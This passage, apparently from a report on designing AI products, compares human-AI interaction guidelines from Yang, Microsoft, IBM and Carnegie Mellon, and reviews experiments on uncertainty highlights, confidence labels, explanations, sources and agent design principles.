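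Storyboards, which are sequences of drawings that show someone using a product, failed too. They normally let a team discuss whether an idea is useful before settling the details. In a writing assistant, the words are both the useful part and the interface, so the designers could not draw one without the other. Their discussions kept returning to whether they were designing "another Clippy", the animated paperclip that used to interrupt people in Microsoft Office.

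The team solved this with a new kind of sketch, called a notebook, which shows a document, the passage a writer has selected and the help they have requested. The team deliberately made the unrealistic assumption that writers always know what to ask for, so designers could postpone deciding when to interrupt them. The language researchers could read the same sketch as the plan for a model, with the selected passage as its input and the requested help as its goal. The researchers stopped asking for data and started discussing which ideas would work.

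Prototyping was harder. A hidden person playing the assistant could not stop using common sense, and simulators with fixed rules were too crude. The team also trained a simple model, but its sentences were so awkward that they distracted from everything else. The team succeeded by imitating the likely errors of each feature separately. To simulate an assistant that only partly understood a document, they used software to translate the text into another language and back, which lost some of the meaning. Choosing the software's second or third suggestion lost more. For generated sentences, they had a program combine contributions from the five hidden people.

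The same 18 writers then tried the prototypes on their own documents, and some changed their minds about what they wanted. Yang reports that people had liked the idea of suggested sentences when they described their needs, but when they saw the suggestions, some asked whether using them was plagiarism. Most looked through many suggestions and took only fragments, and some went through more than 60 "just to get a vibe." Almost all wanted to know where a suggested sentence was heading "two paragraphs later", but the prototype could not show them because it produced only single sentences or phrases.

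As the levels predict, familiar ways of sketching and prototyping failed on the writing assistant, and the team had to adapt them. But none of the five challenges in the paper arose because the assistant learned from its users over time, so the project tests only half of what defines Level 4. The two projects also contradict the prediction in one respect. Writers could try their prototype on real work because a bad sentence does little harm, while the heart specialists had to use invented patients. The levels leave out the harm an error can do, which greatly affects how easily designers can test a product.

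### Four guidelines applied to three products

The levels also imply that the same guideline will take more work to follow in some products than in others. Suppose three teams want to follow Microsoft's Guidelines 1, 2, 9 and 11. One makes a face-detecting camera app (Level 1), another a news feed (Level 4), and the third a general-purpose chatbot. The table gives this report's assessment of whether each team can follow each guideline and what it has to find out first.

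| Guideline | Face detector | News feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make clear what the system can do | Yes, after checking whether it finds faces in profile or behind masks | Partly, after establishing what the ranking favours | Only through examples, after testing the tasks it will advertise |
| 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Yes, after measuring errors by lighting, distance and group of people | Partly, after deciding what counts as a good feed | Task by task, after measuring errors on each kind of request |
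| 9. Support efficient correction | Yes, with little knowledge of the model | Yes for one post; for later posts, after finding out how much one tap changes | Yes for wording; for facts, after testing whether corrections carry through |
| 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Usually, after learning which conditions cause errors | Partly, after checking that the stated reason affected the ranking | Partly, after checking explanations against what produced the answer |

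The face detector is easy because its developers can vary one condition at a time. *Towards Real Smart Apps* (Siu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a makeover app that tells users how to position their face, asks them to move closer if necessary, and counts down three seconds once it has a usable view. Its designers needed to know what distance and angle the model could handle, which they could have learned from a short series of tests. Correcting a missed face takes even less knowledge, because the user can draw a box around it.

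Even measuring a news feed's performance is difficult because posts have no correct order. The team could count clicks, but people also click on posts that infuriate them. The team has to define a good feed before it can tell anyone how well this one performs. Explanations are difficult too, because a label such as "because you follow Maria" may state a true fact that isn't the reason the post appeared. The team could check by removing that factor from the calculation and seeing whether the post moves down.

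Even Guideline 1 is difficult to apply to the chatbot. A feature in Microsoft's *Word Online* that suggests new versions of a sentence illustrates the rule by showing several types of suggestion, such as ones for readability or fluency. This works because the feature only rewrites sentences. Four sample requests on a chatbot's opening screen don't tell the user whether it can handle other requests.

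An average would not help much with Guideline 2 either. A hypothetical chatbot might answer 98% of everyday questions correctly but get only 80% of legal citations right. If nine out of ten requests are everyday questions and the rest are for legal citations, its overall accuracy is 96.2%. A lawyer who trusted that figure would expect about 4 wrong citations in 100 but would get 20.

Users can easily correct a chatbot's wording. For Guideline 9, Microsoft's *Copilot in Word* gives an example of "rich and detailed edits" in a product that generates text. Correcting a fact may not fix everything that depends on it. If a user says that a contract ends in May, not March, the chatbot might change the date but leave a notice period calculated from March. Only testing will show how often this happens. Explanations also need testing, because the model writes them the same way it writes answers, and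 a plausible reason may have played no part in the result. Links to sources are easier to check, but they help only if the sources support the answer.

All four guidelines are still sensible advice for a chatbot, so the comparison gives no reason to discard them. It does support Yang's claim that the same remedy can take much more work in one system than in another. Trying to follow a guideline also helps a team quickly discover what it doesn't know about its model.

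### Where a chatbot fits among the levels

A typical chatbot has the open-ended output of a Level 4 system, but it does not keep learning, because its weights (the numbers the model learned in training) stay fixed while people use it. On a strict reading, it is therefore not a Level 4 system. But placing it lower would be odd, because its output is far more varied than that of a news feed, a standard Level 4 example.

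A chatbot with a memory feature saves notes, such as that the user is vegetarian, and supplies them to the model in later conversations. The chatbot's behaviour therefore changes with use, even though the model stays the same. The developer also replaces the model from time to time, which changes the chatbot's behaviour for all users at once.

These changes call for different tests. If the saved notes are ordinary text, a designer can write six months' worth for an invented user and see that afternoon how the chatbot treats them. A film app stores what it has learned as numbers, which are much harder to read or invent, so its designers may have to wait and watch real viewers. To test a model update, the team can give the old and new models the same few hundred requests and compare the answers. Calling all of these systems "Level 4" would hide the differences that matter most when planning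 tests.

The framework therefore no longer gives a single ranking, but the two properties behind it are still useful. A team can still ask how uncertain a chatbot's capability is and how varied its output is. The team also needs to ask separately what changes the chatbot's behaviour and how often.

Prototyping has also become easier since 2019. A designer can now prompt a language model to simulate the writing assistant, including the kinds of errors a machine makes. This still takes skill. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2026), in *Rethinking HCI Education for the Era of AI*, cite a 2023 study, co-written by Yang, in which people struggled to write effective prompts because they expected the model to respond like a person.

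### What the general rules missed in phone apps and mixed reality

Researchers working on particular kinds of product have complained that the general guidelines leave out what designers most need to know. Siu and colleagues searched 62,822 Android apps for files containing deep learning models. They were able to try 176 of the apps with such files, and found 255 AI features. In their view, Microsoft's guidelines don't cover the differences between such features, and Apple's don't explain how to turn the advice into a working design. Google's manual for app designers had only two examples, object detection and barcode scanning.

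On a phone, the result often depends on how the user holds the camera or how loudly they speak. One designer told the researchers that only talking to AI engineers had shown them how much this mattered. The guideline "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do" does not obviously lead a designer to add an on-screen outline showing users where to put their face. The researchers therefore sorted 759 examples by how much feedback the app gave and put them in a searchable gallery.

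About 92% of the features involved images or video, and many, such as face detection, were fairly simple. So the guidelines can be too general even for the systems that are supposed to be easiest to design, which is unexpected given the levels. Designers of these features mainly needed examples from similar products. The survey covered only models stored on the phone, so it provides little evidence about chatbots, which mostly run on companies' servers.

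Caetano, Aponte and Sra (2024), in *An Interaction Design Toolkit for Physical Task Guidance*, make a similar complaint about AI systems that use mixed reality to coach someone through tasks such as cooking or repairing a machine. In mixed reality, a headset or other device places virtual instructions in the user's real surroundings. The researchers put such systems at Level 4 and argue that existing guidance overlooks many of their problems. For example, the AI's model of the room may conflict with what the user can feel with their hands. A coach that corrects every mistake may also help the user make a good meal without teaching them to cook.

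They also claim that existing guidelines do not address when the AI should communicate, or whether it should use speech or pictures. The claim about timing is too strong, since Microsoft's Guideline 3 is about timing. But that guideline doesn't cover whether the AI should speak or display a warning when the user is holding a hot pan.

The evidence comes from eight prototypes that 25 graduate students made during a ten-week course, using techniques such as acting out scenes with props. It shows which problems designers can foresee, but may not include those that only a working system would reveal. Both research teams were also presenting their own design aids, which gave them a reason to stress the gap. Still, their complaints are consistent with Amershi and colleagues' expectation that some fields would need more specialised guidelines.

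### Whether the difficulty belongs to designers or users

Yang's two properties describe what makes AI hard for designers. In their 2021 workshop paper *How to Manage Output Uncertainty*, Zhang and Hußmann say they believe AI is hard for users because they don't know whether a particular output is correct. Few drivers understand their brakes, but they don't need to because the brakes reliably work. But a program that sorts email by a few simple rules can be completely transparent and still misfile a message, so its user has to keep checking.

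The email program is also an awkward example for Yang, because software with hand-written rules does not count as AI under the 2020 paper's definition. It still makes errors, because no short list of rules captures exactly how a person wants email sorted. Some of the uncertainty that people associate with AI therefore comes from the task, and would remain even if programmers wrote every rule.

Yang could answer that designers must understand a system's capability before they can help users cope with its errors. A designer who doesn't know how often the program misfiles messages cannot decide how prominently to offer a way of checking. This is true, but resolving the designer's uncertainty doesn't necessarily resolve the user's. Even if the designer knows that exactly 5% of messages end up in the wrong folder, the user won't know which ones.

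Zhang and Hußmann's solution is to let people shape a result as they work, instead of asking them to approve or reject a finished one. They describe an image search tool that lets doctors crop the important part of a picture, pin good examples and use sliders to emphasise clinical concepts. Doctors can then use even an imperfect set of results to work towards a better one. A designer who considered only capability and output complexity might not think of this, so the diagnosis should also cover the users' problem.

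### Whether there are only two causes

Other researchers have compiled different lists of what AI changes. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* drew its seven issues from about 890 papers and acknowledges that there may be more. *How Does AI Challenge Design Practice?* (2021) proposes four perspectives for designers to reconsider: product, people, principles and process.

A different list does not by itself refute Yang, because several issues can share one cause. Machine behaviour and autonomy, two of the seven issues, involve unexpected outcomes, which Yang would attribute largely to capability uncertainty. But ethics, another of the seven, does not reduce to either of Yang's two properties.

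The two properties explain why AI is hard to sketch and prototype, which is what the 2020 paper's cases were about, but they don't explain everything that can go wrong with an AI product. In Yang's own projects, some writers would have worried about plagiarism even if the assistant had been perfectly reliable and had offered only one sentence. Some clinicians thought it unethical to apply population statistics to an individual patient, and a more accurate model would not necessarily have changed their minds.

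### Whether lasting principles matter more

A diagnosis of AI's difficulties may also go out of date. Hornbæk and colleagues argue that foundational principles are the most valuable things to teach in university courses, especially when AI is changing quickly. They are writing about education, but the point also applies to Yang's framework.

The writing project supports their view. To help judge new ideas, the team summarised the limits of language technology in four measures. By one measure, generating text was harder than classifying it, and by another, a paragraph was harder to process than a sentence. These measures were useful in 2019 but would seriously mislead anyone planning a product around a current chatbot. The finding that writers want to know where a suggestion is heading has held up much better.

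In an essay for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, Bondre divides design knowledge into lasting principles, methods that designers can adapt, and details that are soon outdated, such as particular prompting techniques. By that division, the four measures are outdated. Yang's two properties look more durable, because designers can ask what any new model does reliably and how varied its output is, even though the answers will change.

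The disagreement is also smaller than it appears. Hornbæk and colleagues themselves think AI is changing the fundamentals of interaction, because it responds unpredictably and can act on its own. Several of the principles they want to teach, such as explainability and shared control, address these properties. Someone must have identified what was different about AI before these became principles.

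Bondre challenges the argument more directly. Most of AI's design problems, Bondre argues, differ from those of other complex technologies in degree and not in kind, so designers should adapt their methods instead of replacing them. The writing project fits this description, since the prototype that worked was a modified Wizard-of-Oz test. But Yang's practical conclusion doesn't require a difference in kind. If output becomes so varied that one hidden person can no longer imitate it, the team needs another method, whether or not the problem is new.

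### What a team can do on Monday

A product team could accept the whole diagnosis and still not know what to do next. *Towards A Process Model for Co-Creating AI Experiences* uses the example of a to-do list that creates tasks automatically from emails. The designers and engineers making this product each need the other's answers first, so the team cannot finish identifying the difficulties before it starts designing.

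Yang's argument is less vulnerable to this than it seems, because it is aimed mainly at researchers and toolmakers. The guidelines can get a product team started. Guideline 2 would prompt the to-do team to ask how often its feature misses a task or invents one. A designer and an engineer could start testing this right away by marking the tasks in 50 of their own emails by hand and comparing them with the tasks an existing language model finds in the same emails.

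Suppose the model gets three of the 50 wrong. The error rate in the sample is 6%, but with so few emails the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. The team shouldn't publish the figure, but it has good reason to let users confirm each task before the app adds it. If all three errors came from long email threads, the first release could leave out such threads.

The estimate holds for similar emails until the next model update, but it can go out of date sooner if the app learns from each user.

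## Guidelines for systems that generate text, images and code

The makers of the to-do list could count errors because each email either contained a task or didn't. With a feature that writes emails or draws pictures, people could disagree about whether a result was a mistake, and running it again would produce a different result. In *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, Weisz, He and colleagues at IBM (2024) argued that such products need their own principles. They thought most earlier guidance dealt with AI that sorts inputs into groups.

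### What the earlier guidelines missed

Google's guidebook advises teams to design for the people who label training data and to weigh false positives against false negatives. Weisz and colleagues object that a team using a ready-made model may have no labelling to do, and that the two error rates "have no meaning" for generated output. The first objection is sound, but the second goes too far, because a summary can omit something important or include something untrue, and a designer often has to decide which risk is worse.

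They consider Microsoft's 18 guidelines easier to adapt, but expect trouble with two. Guideline 1, on making clear what the system can do, is difficult to follow because generative models have abilities that their developers did not foresee and that users discover by trial and error. Guideline 11, on explaining why the system did what it did, may matter less. Someone who wanted a picture of a lighthouse can judge the picture without knowing how the model made it, though a programmer who receives 50 lines of code may well want reasons.

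People also give instructions differently. A user of a generative photo editor asks for a stormy sky instead of darkening the sky with a slider. The system chooses the method, an approach Nielsen calls "intent-based outcome specification". This makes the old usability rules harder to interpret. Weisz and colleagues ask whether an unexpected output is necessarily an error, and whether a "generate" button that gives a new result at every click breaks the consistency heuristic.

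### The six principles

Weisz and colleagues give each principle four strategies, or 24 in total. The table shows one strategy for each.

| Principle | What designers should do | One of its strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Design responsibly | Solve a real problem and limit harm | Decide whether to offer or restrict abilities beyond the intended use |
| Design for mental models | Teach people to work with the system | Explain that one prompt can give several different results |
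| Design for appropriate trust and reliance | Help people judge when to rely on an output | Slow users down at important decisions |
| Design for generative variability | Help people manage outputs that differ | Draw attention to the differences |
| Design for co-creation | Let people influence the result | Let both the user and the AI edit it |
| Design for imperfection | Help people deal with outputs that fall short | Offer ways to improve a flawed output |

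The team regards responsibility, mental models and trust as familiar subjects that generative AI changes, and variability, co-creation and imperfection as new ones. Only the variability principle starts directly from a technical property. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model is drafting a letter and "Dear" has a probability of 0.6 and "Hello" 0.3, about three drafts in ten will begin with "Hello", and those drafts may differ from one another after that word.

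Variation in a system's output for the same input is a different property from output complexity. A route planner can produce millions of routes and still give the same one every time for the same journey and traffic. Designers can sometimes switch the variation off. One of the co-creation strategies is to let users repeat a result by setting the random seed, a number that fixes the system's random choices.

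The principle on imperfection covers technical flaws in the output, such as bugs or false statements, and mismatches between what a person wants, what they type and how the model interprets it. Weisz and colleagues point out that a better model could remove the flaws without resolving the mismatches. For example, a person who asks for "a short, friendly note" hasn't specified how short or how friendly it should be.

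A designer who starts from a property of the technology can work out where that property helps and where it does harm. Suppose each picture a model draws has a 40% chance of suiting the user, independently of the others. A screen with four pictures will then contain at least one suitable picture 87% of the time, and the user will recognise it at a glance. If each answer to a factual question has the same independent chance of being right, four answers will also include a right one 87% of the time, but the user may not know which it is. Weisz and colleagues make a related distinction between exploring possibilities, where variability is an advantage, and optimising a single result, where the user has to narrow the outputs down.

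### How IBM tested them

The team began with a literature review, which produced seven principles and 22 strategies. It then collected comments from a research workshop with about 50 participants and from designers at IBM, where more than 1,000 people viewed a draft.

For the third round, Weisz and colleagues adapted the inspection that Amershi and colleagues had used in 2019. Eighteen IBM practitioners examined nine products, including ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney, GitHub Copilot and the music generator AIVA. They first looked for examples of each principle with the strategies hidden, then read the strategies and matched them to the examples. This change was sensible because people who have just read a strategy tend to see it in too many places.

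The evaluators found 286 examples, with at least one for every strategy they could judge from the screen. They also found that several principles overlapped heavily, and one evaluator wrote, "Again?? I'm not copying my examples another time." The team demoted exploration and optimisation from separate principles to goals that a user might have. Four people who had examined image or music products considered trust irrelevant to those products, but the team kept the principle and added examples of poor quality and bias in creative work.

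In the last round, two IBM product teams applied the principles to their own projects in 90-minute workshops. Four people working on an existing tool for testing prompts came up with 46 design ideas, and ten people planning a research assistant came up with 56.

These tests show that designers can understand the principles and get ideas from them. All the practitioners worked at IBM. They looked for products that applied the principles, not for violations, so the study does not show which principles products neglect most often. As in 2019, nobody compared a product that followed the principles with one that didn't.

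Weisz and colleagues also concede that their principles don't help a designer choose a model or decide when its performance is good enough. This is a large omission, because a team can offer four drafts, an edit button and a warning and still not know whether the model writes usable drafts for its customers. The principles deal with the variety of a system's output much better than with uncertainty about what the system can do.

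### Microsoft's language-model examples

Microsoft kept its 18 guidelines and added examples from language models to its HAX Design Library. Introductory text in Copilot for PowerPoint illustrates a pattern under Guideline 1. An example under Guideline 11 is an explanation in the form of a path drawn through a maze, which the user can check.

Most of the examples are under Guideline 2, "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do". They include:

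- a notice in Hugging Face's chatbot that generated content may be inaccurate or false
- sources in Google Gemini's answers, with help for double-checking them
- answers that begin "I'm not sure, but…"
- a critique in which an AI points out that a list is out of alphabetical order
- a pair of explanations, one arguing that a claim is true and the other that it is false
- coloured highlights on words about which the model was uncertain

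The old guidelines therefore still work quite well as headings. Even variability, which has no guideline, could fit under Guideline 10, since a phone keyboard that offered several words counted as following it in 2019. But Guideline 2 now covers techniques that work in very different ways. The notice is the same whether the answer is excellent or invented. The sources don't include an estimate of accuracy, though users can check the answer against them. A designer who has read only the guideline could choose any of these techniques and believe it was enough.

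Microsoft also lists the same examples under a design goal called appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This goal is much harder to meet than a requirement to display a warning, and experiments can test whether a system meets it. One of the library's examples highlights words to which the model gave a low probability, and another comes from an experiment in which such highlighting did not help.

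### Two ways to highlight uncertain code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two quantities that a coding tool could use to decide what to highlight, the probability that the model gave each token when writing the code and the probability that a programmer would change or delete that token.

Highlighting code that the model gave a low probability can produce very different results from highlighting code that people are likely to edit. Many names would work for a new variable, for example, so the model gives each a fairly low probability even though none is wrong. In the paper's opening illustration, highlighting by probability marks a function name that may be perfectly good, while highlighting by likely edits marks a 1 that should have been −1.

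The researchers took three short programming problems from a practice website and, in June 2022, had Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, produce one flawed solution to each. To estimate which tokens programmers would edit, they asked nine people to repair solutions, with six working on each, and highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. The other version used the model's own probabilities to choose which tokens to highlight. The researchers set its cut-off at about 0.69 so that both versions highlighted roughly the same amount of code, a little over 200 characters.

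Thirty other programmers, all employees of one large technology company, then repaired the three solutions. Each saw one solution without highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted and one with likely edits highlighted, in random order. They had ten minutes per problem and could run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right results.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
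|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Programmers who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no measurable benefit over no highlights. Highlighting likely edits made people significantly faster than highlighting improbable tokens, but its advantage over no highlights was not quite significant (p = 0.066). The time limit cut off many attempts, so the real difference in speed may be larger. The differences in unit test results were not significant, so the experiment does not show that either kind of highlight led to more correct code.

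The programmers would have changed many of the tokens marked as likely to be edited anyway, so Vasconcelos and colleagues compared the same tokens with and without highlights. People left 54% of them unchanged without highlights and 35% with them, so the highlights directed attention. For the improbable tokens, the figures were 77% and 74%. People mostly ignored those highlights, and one programmer called them "noise".

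Even the better highlights could not mark missing code. In one problem, they marked only a stray "0". Deleting it was enough to pass every unit test, but the code still failed in a special case because a line was missing. Three of the nine people with these highlights submitted the incomplete code, a similar share to the other groups, but they did so sooner. Some programmers said they assumed unmarked code was correct.

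The highlights of likely edits were also as good as such highlights could be, because the researchers had watched people repair the same solutions. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has seen. Its maker could train a model on records of past edits, but those records would include edits made for taste and omit any bugs that programmers missed.

Codex is long obsolete, so the minutes saved are weak evidence about current coding tools. The difference between the two quantities is likely to last, because even an excellent model can choose among several good names for a variable. This difference also shows a gap in Guideline 2. Both versions put coloured marks on uncertain code, so an evaluator looking at the screen could record that each one applies the guideline. To learn which one helps, a team has to compare the marks with the actual errors and with what users do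 next.

### Stated confidence

A similar problem affects text. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with gpt-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. The shading was based on the model's own token probabilities, which had failed for code.

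People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI in 73% of cases, compared with 67% for people who saw no confidence measure. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, and no version significantly improved the share of questions people got right. People who saw the diagram clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. Only the shading was based on token probabilities, while the scores for answers and steps came from asking the model how sure it was. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of shading words from the effect of how confidence was measured.

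Users also disagree about what "confidence" means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was right or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work, which would give that user a reason not to check it.

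The team then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots included a confidence label, a percentage or source icons. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. Among answers that stated a confidence level, they rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Stated confidence and actual correctness therefore had similarly small effects on people's ratings.

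Warren and colleagues paired high and low confidence labels with both right and wrong answers, so their result doesn't show what a well-calibrated label would do. They also measured people's opinions, not whether anyone would have taken the dose. But the result suggests that a badly calibrated label can mislead people as easily as a well-calibrated one can inform them.

### Explanations and sources

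*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how people used an AI's answers. Each of the 308 participants answered eight hard yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta gave an answer alone or with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The researchers prepared the material in mid-2024 with GPT-4o and the search engine Perplexity.

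The first two columns of figures show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two show how many of their final answers would be right at two levels of AI accuracy. The 50% column matches the experiment, and the 95% column is a calculation that assumes people would behave the same way with a better AI.

| What Theta gave | Followed a right answer | Followed a wrong answer | Final answers right, AI 50% accurate | Final answers right, AI 95% accurate |
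|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 75% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 71% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 77% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more whether it was right or wrong. This supports the concern about Guideline 11 that arose from Li and colleagues' survey, in which merely offering an explanation raised trust. People given sources, by contrast, followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The figures for answers given alone are odd because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people guess wrong.

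Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click them. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Worse sources could reverse the effect, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support.

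Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. People followed 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions were a useful clue, but most people missed them or accepted the answers anyway. Better models probably contradict themselves less, so their remaining errors would lack this clue.

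A warning can also reduce reliance on wrong answers without making reliance more appropriate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person experiment that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced overreliance in at least some conditions but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. This can happen if a warning makes people reject as many right answers as wrong ones. *PaperTrail* (2026) adds that the highlights and the implied answers often slowed people down.

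### When errors become rare

None of these experiments tested a model that is current in late 2026, so the error rates are out of date. People's reactions to a percentage or a list of links may change more slowly. Researchers also made wrong answers common so that they would have enough to study. Half of the answers were wrong in both Kim's and Villavicencio's experiments.

In the table above, sources alone gave the best results when the AI was right half the time. At 95% accuracy, an explanation with sources would do better, but accepting every answer would beat all four designs. At that accuracy, a warning has to be precise to be worth showing. Suppose it leads a user to reject all five wrong answers in a hundred, but also ten of the 95 right ones. If the user cannot find the right answer some other way, the warning does more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer is more than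 twice as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is likely for the dose of a blood pressure drug and unlikely for a first draft of a birthday message.

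## Guidelines for AI agents

A user can check a birthday message written by a chatbot before sending it. An AI agent may also look up the address and send the message, so a mistake can reach the recipient before the user sees it. Researchers and companies have begun to publish design guidance for agents. One research team claims its principles don't depend on the underlying technology, which is close to the opposite of Yang's advice to start by identifying what makes the technology difficult.

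### What agents add for a designer

Suppose a doctor falls ill and the clinic tells an agent to move 40 appointments. Over two days the agent reads the calendar, finds free times, texts the patients and deals with their replies.

Even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a job of this length. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its own mistakes, it will complete a 20-step task correctly 82% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. An agent that catches some of its mistakes will do better, but a receptionist who watches the first five texts go out still learns little about the last five.

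The agent may also remember from month to month that a patient prefers mornings. If the patient has since changed jobs, that memory is wrong, and nobody will find out until the agent offers the wrong times. Designers therefore have to decide whether users can see and edit what the agent remembers.

Some of the agent's actions are hard to undo. The receptionist can change the calendar back, but a patient who has read the text may already have taken Thursday off work.

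Control also passes back and forth between the receptionist and the agent. The receptionist might take a call from one patient, move that appointment by hand and leave the rest to the agent. The agent must not overwrite the change, and the receptionist needs to know which patients the agent has already texted. Horvitz's rule for whether to act or ask covers one decision at a time, but this job involves dozens, and each limits the options for the next.

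### Fourteen principles from 106 papers

In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, published in June 2026, Haiyi Zhu and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argue that developers should judge agents by how they work with people as well as by the tasks they complete alone. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from about 20% to over 90% within eighteen months, but software maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' passing fixes. This rejection rate is good evidence that the test overstates how useful agents are, but weaker evidence about how well they work with people, because a maintainer may reject a fix for clumsy code that more communication would not improve.

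The team searched the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing research, for papers published since 2019 whose titles contained "human-agent" or both "agent" and "design". The search found 216 records, 211 of them with full text. Zhu read the titles and abstracts and kept 168, and the four researchers then read those in full and kept 106. The search would have missed papers on "copilots" or "assistants" unless their titles also contained those terms. Negotiation is the largest specific field the team names, with 14 papers. The team does not name software development as a field.

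The researchers grouped the findings into 15 candidate principles. They dropped one because it concerned the design process and not the agent's behaviour.

| When | Principle | What designers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Set accurate expectations | Brief users on what the agent is for and what it can't do |
| Initially | 2. Calibrate anthropomorphism to task and context | Make the agent only as human-like as the task requires |
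| Initially | 3. Establish clear relational framing | Make plain whether it is, for example, an assistant or a companion |
| During interaction | 4. Negotiate shared control | Let control shift as the task and its risks change |
| During interaction | 5. Make intent transparent | Show what the agent plans and why, in as much detail as the user needs |
| During interaction | 6. Use appropriate social cues | Use warmth without encouraging blind trust |
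| During interaction | 7. Manage proactive initiative | Avoid interruptions that aren't urgent |
| Over time | 8. Adapt to user state dynamically | Follow what users do, not only what they said at the start |
| Over time | 9. Capture user goals and values in memory | Store what users want to achieve as well as what they did |
| Over time | 10. Actively prevent unhealthy dependency | Remove features, such as flattery, that foster needless reliance |
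| Over time | 11. Maintain behavioral consistency | Prefer predictable errors to random ones |
| When things go wrong | 12. Support shared repair | Divide the work of clearing up misunderstandings between user and agent |
| When things go wrong | 13. Tailor recovery to failure type | Concentrate on preventing the most costly errors |
| When things go wrong | 14. Combine cognitive and affective repair | Explain what went wrong and acknowledge the mistake |

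The four stages come from Microsoft's list, and several principles closely resemble its guidelines. Principles 2, 3, 10 and 14 have no close counterpart in that list. These principles concern the relationship people form with an agent, which mattered less for a parking reminder or an email filter.

One study behind the principles found that in creative work, the agent should lead while setting goals and the human should lead during revisions, so a single fixed level of autonomy would be wrong at one of those stages. Another found that what people did during a session often differed from the preferences they stated at the start. A third found that warmth made agents more desirable as teammates even though competence better predicted performance, so a product team that asked users which agent they liked could pick the worse one.

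Five studies support the principle on shared control, while the one on shared repair comes mainly from a single experiment.

### Nine agents rated

Three of the researchers then used the principles to inspect nine agents already on the market, spending about an hour and a half on each. They used each agent first as a newcomer and then as a returning user. They rated each applicable principle from −2 if the agent violated it to +2 if the agent followed it.

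| Agent | What it does | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | General assistant | +1.14 |
| Claude Chat | General assistant | +0.64 |
| Claude Code | Writes and runs code | +0.43 |
| Ash | Offers emotional support | −0.20 |
| Pine AI | Negotiates bills and manages subscriptions | −0.25 |
| Consensus | Searches and summarises academic papers | −0.31 |
| Character.ai | Plays characters for conversation and companionship | −0.36 |

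The other two, the general-purpose agent Manus and the design tool Claude Design, fell in between. Among the principles, prevention of unhealthy dependency scored lowest, at −1.22. Relational framing averaged −0.67 and memory of goals and values −0.50. Agents followed the principles for the middle of an interaction most consistently and broke those for long-term use most often.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents in emotionally sensitive or high-stakes settings follow the principles least. But Consensus also scored low, though searching for research papers is not an emotionally sensitive task. The three highest scores all went to products from OpenAI and Anthropic, so large companies may score higher because they have more designers.

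The panel was also very small, and its members had written the principles they were applying. The paper's chart shows one evaluator's rating for each combination of agent and principle, and all the averages above are consistent with whole-number ratings by one person. ChatGPT's +1.14 is 16 points spread over 14 principles. A second evaluator who rated ChatGPT one step lower on every principle would still have given it an average of +0.14, well above Character.ai's score. The gap between Character.ai and Ash is much less secure, because raising two of Character.ai's ratings by one step each would close it.

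The score for preventing dependency would still be low, at −0.22, if all nine ratings were one step higher. But the evaluators had only about 90 minutes with each agent, and dependency develops over months. They could see whether an agent flattered them or invited them to stay, but had to infer the rest. They also had trouble seeing how agents recovered from different kinds of failure, and judged that principle applicable to only four of the nine agents.

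### Whether the principles depend on the technology

Many of the 106 papers describe agents that followed scripts or fixed rules, or that worked in one narrow field. Zhu and colleagues accept that readers may doubt whether such evidence applies to agents built on language models. They argue that their principles are "durable and not dependent on the specific agent technology" because they reflect the relationship between people and agents rather than how an agent works. They add that the principles are more urgent for more capable agents.

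If they are right, a team can begin with the principles and leave the technology to the engineers, but if Yang is right, the team first has to find out what makes its particular system hard to design. One way to test the claim is to ask, for each principle, what changes for the designer when a language model replaces a script.

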